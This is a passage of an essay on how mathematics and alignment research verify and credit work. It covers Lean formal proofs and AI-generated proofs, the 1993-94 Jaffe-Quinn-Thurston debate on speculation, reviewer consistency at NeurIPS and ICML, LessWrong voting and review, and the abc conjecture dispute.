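Contributors could still make mistakes that the kernel alone would not catch. Someone might assume the conclusion as a new axiom, for example, so an additional checker confirmed that no proof relied on axioms outside a short approved list. The programs that derived the other 21 million or so answers from the proved ones ran outside Lean, so people had to test them like any other software.

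The maintainers also reviewed the definitions, which Lean accepts without checking that they match the intended concepts. Bolan and colleagues regret that there were too few maintainers at the start. The participants built a theory of one kind of magma without realizing that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had the concept. Machine checking made their contributions trustworthy but didn't alert them to earlier work, and by the time they noticed, switching would have taken too much effort.

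### AI and formal proof in 2026

Language models played a small part in the Equational Theories Project, mostly by helping to write code. By late 2026, they were writing complete formal proofs of major theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) compares this with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

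AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had not. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it, several independent programs had accepted it, and volunteers had certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, who had worked on admissible sets for Polymath8, posted many of the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

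Reading 17 million lines without a break, at one line a second, would take more than six months. Mathematicians accepted the proof before any of them could have read it all, just as Tao's volunteers accepted proofs from people they didn't know. Some of the people behind Polymath want to use AI for the discussion as well. Gowers is on the team for Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a platform where AI would manage conversations, contribute ideas and verify proofs.

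### What a proof checker does not settle

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proof, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Stating the theorem for all natural numbers makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since Lean would reject every attempted proof.

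A bad definition can do more harm if it makes a theorem too easy to prove. Suppose a researcher wants a general theory of systems whose parts combine in pairs, and defines them by one of the 4,694 laws, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z). The researcher proves that the order of combination never matters in such a system, and Lean accepts the proof. The theorem is correct, but the defining law holds only in magmas with a single element, where every other law also holds because both sides of any equation are that element.

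It is hard to tell from the equation that the law holds only in magmas with one element, and mathematicians needed computers to find all the known proofs. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496, or nearly a third, hold only in such magmas. The researcher could have discovered the problem by looking for an example with two elements, but Lean does not require this check.

Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so its definitions were not in doubt. A harder case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This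 is reasonable because mathematicians already believed the classification, and a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false. In a field without established theorems, an unexpectedly easy proof might instead suggest that the definition is empty.

People can also be wrong about what a machine has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only one of the conjecture's corollaries.

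Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, even if the theorem is correct and the definitions are right. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to tidy up the AI's code for their own version, but found it easier to throw it away and write the proof properly, still with help from AI. They wanted a proof that others could learn from and extend, but the machine had checked only that the AI's proof was correct.

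Avigad and colleagues build formal libraries themselves, so they have reason to value well-organised code, but they don't dismiss work by AI. They praise OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Other mathematicians later built on both results.

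## Norms about speculation, proof and credit

Lean rejects an incomplete proof, but in most venues only the field's norms stop an author from calling a sketch a theorem. Mathematicians argued about these norms in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1993 and 1994. The mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn began with an article on the dangers of speculation. The geometer William Thurston, whose work they had criticised, replied with an essay on what mathematicians are trying to achieve. The *Bulletin* also printed shorter replies from fifteen other people.

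### Jaffe and Quinn's argument

Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, divide mathematical work into two stages. First people develop intuitions, make conjectures and sketch reasons to believe them. Then they correct and prove the conjectures. Jaffe and Quinn compare proof to experiment in physics, because both show which claims are reliable and often lead to new discoveries. They wrote the paper because physicists working on string theory, most famously Edward Witten, had begun to produce striking mathematics without proofs, and some mathematicians were starting to do the same.

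Mathematicians don't object to speculation that is openly labelled as conjecture. André Weil's conjectures about counting the solutions of equations guided a whole field until Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne proved them, and everyone understood in the meantime that they were unproven. Speculation causes problems when someone announces a speculative result as if it were established.

In Jaffe and Quinn's account, mathematicians don't usually give credit twice for the same result, so the person who announces a theorem gets the credit even if the proof is only a sketch. Completing the proof may take years but is seen as filling in the details of someone else's theorem, so able people work on something else. Meanwhile nobody knows which parts of the theory are reliable, which makes it risky to build on. Work in the area stops until someone happens to complete the proof with methods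 developed for other problems, where credit was still available. In Heesen's model, by contrast, the published stage is finished, which helps everyone move on to the next.

In 1973, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe's group went back to the problem and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn also cite Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper on topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Others did not really begin to develop its ideas for fifteen or twenty years, and Jaffe and Quinn think this was because Poincaré claimed too much and proved too little.

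Their remedy was "truth in advertising". They proposed that speculative work should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". The title should include a word such as "speculative", so that citations carry the warning too. Journals should publish announcements of results only after the full paper has been accepted. A major share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof.

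### Thurston's reply

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) thought that Jaffe and Quinn had misjudged what mathematicians produce. He thought mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way they do it. His example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a huge computer calculation. The proof was controversial, but Thurston thought few people seriously doubted it. He thought it was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the calculation didn't help them.

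Understanding is hard to write down. The derivative of a function, for instance, can be thought of as the slope of its graph, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation near a point, but the differences between these ways of thinking fade when they are translated into a formal definition. Thurston observed that a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a close colleague in minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and the paper takes hours or days to read. He concluded that a field's knowledge exists mainly in the minds and conversations of its members, and that documents play a supporting role. He also thought that people are bad at checking formal correctness line by line but good at noticing where an idea is weak.

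Thurston wanted clearer proofs, so that readers could find any weakness more easily, but he did not want lower standards of proof. He also thought mathematicians cared too much about credit for theorems. He compared them to a soccer team, where one or two players score the goals but nobody thinks the others wasted their time.

Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that most mathematicians lack Thurston's abilities or contacts and have to rely on the literature. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as one that experts believed before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The experts had been right about the approach, but the matter was not settled until Wiles and Richard Taylor wrote a corrected proof the following year.

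### Two fields and two ways of sharing

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. He did so partly by comparing two episodes from his career.

The first case concerned foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. Thurston entered this young field as a graduate student and quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. He published the most important proofs. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering the field. He believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained.

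Thurston gave two reasons for the exodus. His papers assumed background knowledge that researchers in the field had never written down in a standard form, so newcomers found them forbidding. People also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems, while he had thought they wanted answers.

This case supports only part of Jaffe and Quinn's argument. It fits their point about credit well, since one person took most of the credit available. But Thurston had real proofs, so a rule against speculation would have changed nothing.

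Thurston behaved differently in the second episode. He conjectured that every three-dimensional space in a broad class can be cut into pieces that each have a standard geometry, and two or three years later he proved this for a large class of them. The conjecture went against thirty years of work in topology, and hardly anyone had the background to follow the proof. He began sending out notes from his graduate course every couple of months, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that a single passage could take their seminar three weeks. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true of other parts.

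He therefore put most of his effort into teaching the concepts and was slow to publish proofs, partly to leave room for others to earn credit. Other mathematicians later found and published their own proofs of his theorem, and he thought the field was thriving.

Jaffe and Quinn had described the same episode as a failure. They wrote that the proof "was never fully published" and that for many researchers the claim became a roadblock. Both sides offered only impressions, and the two subjects differed in more than how Thurston shared his ideas, so the comparison can't show that sharing made the difference. Thurston admitted that he should have published more, but he correctly expected a proof of the full conjecture to need a different approach. Grigori Perelman used one in his proof, which he released as preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent to a journal.

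### Objections to both sides

Some of the other replies fit neither position. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), the mathematician Armand Borel rejected dividing mathematics into a part with proofs and a part without, and said that what the field needed least was "pundits who issue prescriptions". He trusted mathematicians to correct their errors eventually. But he suspected that the lack of solid foundations was harming Thurston's programme.

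Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, thought labels would miss the most difficult case, the honest mistake. An author who sincerely believes a proof is complete will not call it a conjecture, and a referee who shares the author's intuitions may agree. Experts also lend support to such claims by repeating them in lectures. This is a problem for Thurston's position as well, because people far from the main research centres hear the claim without hearing how much the experts privately discount it. Gray added that allowing mathematicians to publish speculative papers might tempt good ones to stop before they had tried their hardest to find a proof.

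Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, supported labels but thought "conjecture" covered too much, from guesses to results nobody seriously doubted, so he proposed a scale.

| Label | What the author tells the reader |
|---|---|
| A | The paper contains a complete, rigorous proof |
| B | The paper has at most a sketch, but the author has worked out the full proof |
| C | The paper is for physicists, but conditions that make it rigorous are easy to supply |
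| D | The proof is rigorous but relies on results that have only informal support |
| E | The proof has gaps that the author believes need no essentially new ideas |
| F | The argument is informal, and these methods can't make it rigorous |

Schwarz also refused to decide in advance whether the informal argument or the rigorous proof deserves more credit, because the proof can be a hundred times harder than the argument or just an exercise for a careful student. Michael Atiyah, a geometer, gave the example of W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of an important theory was faulty. Others proved it correctly, but mathematicians still gave Hodge most of the credit because the idea mattered more. Norms about credit seem to have been more flexible than Jaffe and Quinn's argument requires, at least for famous people.

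### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Jaffe and Quinn's most serious warning was about the Italian geometers who classified algebraic surfaces, which are surfaces defined by polynomial equations, in the decades around 1900. Their leading figures were Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) describes a nearly experimental method. Castelnuovo and his colleagues collected examples, guessed properties that all the examples should share, tested the guesses on new examples, and only then looked for a proof.

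In an 1889 paper, Castelnuovo relied on a principle he couldn't prove, and told readers so. He thought such attempts useful to science "when we explicitly state what we admit and what we prove". Felix Klein gave the first proof three years later, and Severi gave an algebraic one in 1921.

Enriques trusted his intuition even when he couldn't prove a statement. Once, after he and his student Fabio Conforto had both failed to prove one, Conforto told him that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that Conforto might as well deny seeing the dog. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that a way of doing mathematics can't last long if only exceptionally talented people can do it, because nobody else can check or continue the work.

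The school also had no reliable way to settle disputes. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) examines one between Enriques and Severi that ran through articles published from 1921 to 1949. The geometer David Mumford wrote in *Re: Errors in Mathematics* (1994) that Severi began with brilliant and correct discoveries but later published books full of errors, and that outsiders no longer knew what the school had proved. In 1946, for example, Severi claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips, but mathematicians now know of one with 65. Oscar Zariski and Weil spent much of the 1940s and 1950s rebuilding the field on new algebraic foundations.

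Much of the older work survived. The classification of surfaces was essentially right, and Mumford later found that even one of Enriques's most doubtful arguments was close to a proof. In 1936, Enriques had tried to prove a central theorem about surfaces by reasoning about curves "infinitely close" to a given curve, without defining them. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, translated the argument and concluded that Enriques had anticipated Grothendieck's key idea by decades but lacked the algebra to express it. Grothendieck's definitions made such arguments precise. Precise methods also showed that the theorem fails in some number systems Enriques had not considered.

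The Italian school produced good results for about fifty years, so informal standards alone don't explain its decline. Castelnuovo and Enriques usually warned readers about weak points, and Severi's later books did much of the damage. Gray adds that the school's work seems to lack rigour partly because Zariski later changed the standards and asked new questions.

### Premature claims and premature formality

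A claim is premature if its author presents it as established before anyone can check it, as Severi did. Formality is premature if researchers settle on exact definitions and prove theorems from them before they know whether the definitions capture what they want to study. The law that holds only in magmas with one element is an extreme example, because impressive theorems are easy to prove from it but apply only to those magmas.

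Measures against one of these mistakes can encourage the other. A venue that accepts only proved theorems will get few premature claims, but its authors will have a reason to choose whatever definitions make theorems easy to prove. It would also have turned away Enriques in 1936, when nobody had the definitions he needed. Morris Hirsch gave another example in his 1994 reply to Jaffe and Quinn. In his 1925 book on Riemannian spaces, a very general kind of curved space, Élie Cartan remarked that they were difficult to define and never defined them. Hirsch called the book marvellous mathematics, and later mathematicians made it rigorous without difficulty.

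Schwarz limited his scale to papers with rigorous definitions, but in a preparadigmatic field the definitions are often the most speculative part. Suppose someone defines a goal-directed system and proves that every such system resists being switched off. The paper could deserve an A for its proof even if the definition leaves out most of the systems people worry about. The paper therefore needs a second label for how well the definition fits. To support that label, a venue could ask authors for a few clear examples the definition should include, a few it should exclude, and the result of testing it on each.

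A venue could also have a separate section for proposed definitions and open problems, so that authors don't have to attach a theorem to an idea that isn't ready for one. To address Gray's worry about authors giving up too early, the venue could require them to describe what they tried to prove and where they got stuck. Posing a problem is easy, so whoever poses one should probably get most of the credit only after others have made progress on it.

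Checking deserves its own credit. If a venue publishes completed proofs and counterexamples as full papers, researchers get credit for filling in someone else's details, and an early announcement does less harm. Checkers can also correct the labels that researchers give their own arguments. Enriques called his 1936 argument "fully rigorous", which would be an A on Schwarz's scale. When Castelnuovo edited Enriques's last book for publication after his death, he kept the argument but warned readers that it had many gaps and might, if someone completed it, become the starting point for a systematic theory. His description is closer to an E, and it was more useful to readers than Enriques's label or omitting the argument would have been.

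## Peer review and voting where standards of quality are disputed

In his note on Enriques's proof, Castelnuovo judged that the argument had gaps but was still worth completing. Reviewers have to decide both whether the problem is worth the work and whether the details are correct.

In an established field, reviewers mostly check details. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why in a comment on *Review AI Alignment posts*, in which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, appealed for reviews. To judge a paper's importance, a typical academic reviewer only confirms that it addresses a problem the field already cares about and doesn't repeat earlier work. The reviewer can be brief because other people decided which problems were important long before, when they wrote the textbooks and chose what to fund.

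Reviewers in a preparadigmatic field have no earlier decision to rely on. They may agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether to publish it, much as the two researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same five theorems about idealised agents. A third reviewer would add another opinion without settling the question.

### How often reviewers agree

The best evidence on how much reviewers agree comes from machine learning, where conferences review full papers and carry as much prestige as journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

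In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment in which two committees independently reviewed the same NeurIPS submissions, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9 percent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers (23.0 percent). Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35.1 percent. In both years, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if a different committee had decided.

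Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened in 2021 if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Share if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Accepted papers, without those marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
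| The papers actually accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers, plus those marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The committees did only slightly better than chance at agreeing on the very best papers. A highly selective venue may therefore give a lot of prestige to authors whose papers were accepted mostly by luck.

When the organisers asked committee members about the disagreements, 48 percent of the responses described the paper as borderline. In other cases, the committees differed about how valuable the contribution was, or one had found a problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Few people changed their minds after seeing the other committee's reviews, and only 7 percent of responses said the other committee had been right.

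Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each reviewer's score into three parts: a quality that all the reviewers of a paper recognise, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With harshness removed, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the variation was a matter of opinion. They then counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones. The reviewers may have been somewhat better than this suggests, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and because citations partly measure fashion.

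More agreement between committees would not necessarily be an improvement. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would be consistent and wrong. It may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, because then no type of paper is always rejected. Where there are rival schools, two committees drawn from the same school would probably agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did, but papers from the other schools would have little chance of acceptance.

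### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning conferences have kept growing. Submissions to ICML, one of the largest, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Many researchers believe that growth has made reviewing more random, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no clear sign of this. Huang used public review scores from another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers' opinions varied, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend over those years, although submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. This method is less reliable than an experiment. When Huang tested it against the 2021 results for NeurIPS papers that reached a decision, it estimated 21.9 percent disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while the actual figure was 26.6 percent.

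Reviewers also often overlook major errors, according to studies cited in *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had planted. The paper reports a much larger experiment at ICML 2026. For some of the papers, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers either to a complete ban on language models or to a policy that let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge it. The acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0 and 26.5 percent. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The choice between these two policies therefore made little difference to acceptance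 rates, but the experiment does not show that AI makes little difference to reviewing.

Language models might do better than people at parts of peer review. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,963 ICLR submissions. The system sorted papers into accepted and rejected with 81.8 percent accuracy, against 83.9 percent for the average human reviewer. It was good at checking facts and covering the literature, and worse at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions. Models have improved a lot since then, and AI now proves major theorems, so a current system would probably check the details of a theoretical paper much better. It is harder to test whether a model can judge a paper's importance, because accuracy is measured against decisions people have already made, and in a field without a paradigm people dispute those decisions.

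### How reviewers treat novel work

Reviewers have rejected many papers that later became famous. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) cites a collection of classic economics articles that leading journals rejected, including some that won their authors a Nobel Prize. It also describes a 1982 study in which two psychologists resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them. Nine went unrecognised, and reviewers rejected eight of those nine, often for "serious methodological flaws".

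Neither example proves that reviewers dislike new ideas. The psychology articles weren't especially novel, so their rejection mainly shows that reviewers are inconsistent. The other example is a selective sample, because nobody compiles lists of strange papers that reviewers rejected and everyone rightly forgot.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Novel journal manuscripts, by contrast, were more likely to be accepted in a 2022 study by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, who analysed more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. They counted a manuscript as novel if its references included unusual combinations of journals. The most novel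 fifth had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. But manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional had an even larger advantage, 16.3 points over the least conventional.

Journals seem to welcome a new idea if its author connects it to work that reviewers already know. This is much easier in biology than in a field where each school has its own literature. There, a paper connected to one school's work looks conventional to that school and foreign to the others, so whether it is accepted depends on which reviewers the editor chooses. This gives editors a lot of power. In philosophy, which has never had one agreed method, G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle edited the journal *Mind* in succession for much of the twentieth century, and their preferences for certain approaches radically changed its contents.

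### Whether to review before publication

The philosophers Heesen and Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that science should abolish review before publication. Scientists, rather than editors, would decide when a paper was ready and post it on an archive like arXiv. Other people could then comment, the author could post new versions, and journals would select from what was already public.

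Heesen and Bright expect several benefits. Scientists would see results months earlier and waste less time duplicating them. They would choose what to review instead of taking whatever editors sent them. Libraries would save money. Running arXiv cost about $10 an article according to a 2013 estimate, while publishing and distributing a journal article cost about £4,000 according to a 2008 report. Careers would also depend less on what two or three reviewers predicted about a paper and more on whether other scientists used it.

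Heesen and Bright's case also depends on the claim that little would be lost without peer review. They argue that if reviewers could detect quality, they would agree more often than they do. Reviewers also rarely detect fraud, because reading a paper doesn't reveal whether the author invented the data. Defenders of peer review might answer that reviewers disagree because they reasonably weigh virtues differently. Heesen and Bright reply that this makes matters worse, because the approval of two experts is then a poor guide to whether a third, with different standards, should read the paper. They were writing about science in general, but the point is strongest for a preparadigmatic field.

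Heesen and Bright admit two difficulties with ending peer review before publication. Journalists and policymakers rely on peer review as a guarantee and would need a replacement. And if nobody is obliged to read an unknown author's paper, readers may choose famous authors, who then become more famous. They suggest that something like an editor could find reviewers for each new paper after it appears, but they leave the second problem open.

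Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that Heesen and Bright ignore what it would take to change systems, overlook ways in which review before publication can prevent bias, and don't consider the harm from the larger number of papers that scientists would publish. The first objection has little force for alignment research, where many authors already post their work before any formal review. The second has more force, because readers of a forum usually know whether an author is a student or the founder of an institute, while an anonymous reviewer may not. The third has become much more serious since 2022 because AI has made papers so easy to write.

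Removing editors would still leave attention unequal. Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, argues that scientists can't read everything and will always need some sign of what is worth reading. Without editors, they would rely on citation counts and search rankings, which have their own biases and which nobody has a professional duty to make fair. Forum readers rely on votes in the same way.

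### What votes measure

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, readers can vote each post and comment up or down. The resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays the post. Authors also accumulate karma from what they write, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. Voting takes a second, so a post may get a hundred votes, whereas a journal would have found three reviewers.

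Arvan and colleagues argue that open review by many readers would sort papers better than journals do, because large numbers can make up for a lack of individual skill. This idea goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of correctly judging whether a paper is good, a majority vote will be right 65 percent of the time with three reviewers, 68 percent with five, and 98 percent with 101.

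The theorem assumes that reviewers judge independently, but voters who can see a post's score may not. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in an experiment published in 2013, using more than 100,000 comments on a news site. They randomly gave each new comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The upvote made the first person to see the comment 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. The downvote made no lasting difference because other users corrected it. The upvote raised scores for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but the experimenters could not detect an effect for economics or information technology.

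Arvan and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. Researchers who bet on which published findings other laboratories will be able to replicate can see everyone else's opinion in the prices, but they predict at least as well as researchers who answer a survey privately. This is encouraging, but bettors lose money when they are wrong, and each replication eventually succeeds or fails. Someone who upvotes a popular post about the theory of agency loses nothing if the post is wrong, and may never find out that it is. Readers probably also rely more on the score of a difficult post they can't judge themselves than on the score of a comment on the news.

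The other assumption is that there is a correct answer for voters to find. Arvan and colleagues defend it by arguing that any peer review would make no sense without some shared idea of quality. But suppose 60 percent of a forum's voters belong to one school and 40 percent to another, and people upvote only posts that follow their own school's approach. Posts from the larger school will score higher whether there are a hundred voters or ten thousand. Extra votes would measure the relative size of the schools more precisely without helping to determine which approach is better.

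A post's karma therefore depends on how many people saw it, whether they agreed with it, which school they belong to and how the first few people voted. Since 2022, LessWrong has let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a well-argued comment can have high karma and low agreement. This is an improvement, but voters still can't indicate that a post chose the right problem and got the mathematics wrong.

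### The LessWrong review

Votes in the first few days also come too early to show whether anyone will use a post. Since 2019, LessWrong has held an annual review of posts that are at least a year old. Users nominate posts, cast preliminary votes to decide which ones deserve the most attention, write reviews, and then vote again. By then the initial excitement has faded, and some people have tried to build on the ideas.

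Habryka hoped to extend this to alignment research. Many people in the field had told him they wanted more review, but he hesitated to set up anything official because shared standards are hard to create in a preparadigmatic field. The annual review already existed, so he asked alignment researchers to use it for posts from 2021. Users had nominated 88 posts, and Habryka thought the leading ones needed serious scrutiny because people might base new research on them for years.

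Shah doubted that peer review would help. He thought a lot of alignment writing was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he thought unlikely. He also expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a kind of work was worth doing at all, though he would have found comments on the details more useful.

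One commenter suggested dividing each review into a section on the work's importance and another on its details, and thought forum discussions had plenty about importance but too little about details. Requiring both sections would at least stop reviewers from dismissing a paper without looking at its argument. Reviewers would still need expertise, though, and Shah thought typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers in that field.

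Another commenter replied that reviewers can catch errors without reasoning better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose an author leaves ten errors in a paper, and a less careful reviewer normally catches 30 percent of errors. The reviewer will find about three of the ten if the two tend to miss different things, but may find none if they tend to miss the same things. Shah accepted that he had overstated his point, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

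The reply is logically correct, and it is a reason to choose reviewers from another school, who are less likely to share the author's blind spots. But they may also lack the background to follow the argument. A specialist in the theory of agents might have little to say about an experiment on the internal workings of a neural network. The best reviewer is probably someone with enough training to follow each step and no commitment to the conclusion, and a small field may have very few such people.

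These few people are also busy. Shah already gave authors detailed feedback in private. He estimated that writing it for the public would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, which partly compensates them for this work.

Shah had also spent about six months debating the field's basic disagreements, and thought the main difficulty was finding a way to make progress on them. Another participant said that long public dialogues between MIRI's leaders and their critics had changed many readers' minds, but not those of the people arguing. A review of a few paragraphs won't settle disagreements about what is important if months of discussion can't.

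Correctness and importance may need to be judged at different times. One commenter suggested that a detailed check is most useful soon after publication, and a broader assessment about two years later. This seems right, because an error does more damage the longer other people build on it, while nobody can know at the start whether a definition will prove useful. An annual review is well timed for judging importance but too late to be the main check on correctness.

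### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Even when everyone agrees that a problem matters, a journal's approval may not settle whether a proposed solution is correct. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is smaller than c. The conjecture states, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than this product. Mathematicians care about the conjecture because many other results would follow from it.

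In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The papers ran to about 500 pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone, so very few people could read them. In 2018 two German specialists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that one essential step did not follow and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified and misunderstood his theory.

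In April 2020, a journal run by Mochizuki's institute accepted his papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, and it published them the next year. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling the papers. Scholze continued to reject the proof, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still considered the conjecture unproved.

The journal's approval changed few minds because mathematicians already had better evidence. They could read Scholze and Stix's objection and Mochizuki's reply, while the referees were anonymous and had published no answer to the objection. Readers had to trust the journal's independence, and its connection to Mochizuki made that difficult even if the referees did their work honestly. An alignment journal whose editors and authors come from the same few institutes could have a similar problem, which it could reduce by publishing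 the reviewers' reasons and asking known critics to review.

Arvan and colleagues cite Mochizuki's proof as evidence that open discussion can work, since many mathematicians examined it without any journal asking them to, even though it was long and difficult. But they did not reach agreement. Another of the paper's examples ended differently. Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, put a theory of everything on arXiv in 2007, and physicists who discussed it online reached a consensus that it was flawed. The difference may be that many physicists knew the mathematics Lisi used, while hardly anyone knew Mochizuki's. A new theoretical field is more like Mochizuki's case, because authors often invent the concepts that reviewers need in order to judge their work. Mochizuki has since supported translating his theory into Lean, where a computer could check the disputed step.

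### AI-written submissions

AI has made it possible to write much more than reviewers and voters have time to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap.

A limit of this kind lowers the number of papers per author, which should help readers keep up. But it doesn't limit the number of authors or depend on the quality of their papers. A mathematician with three good short papers has to delay one, while a thousand people can still submit one worthless paper each.

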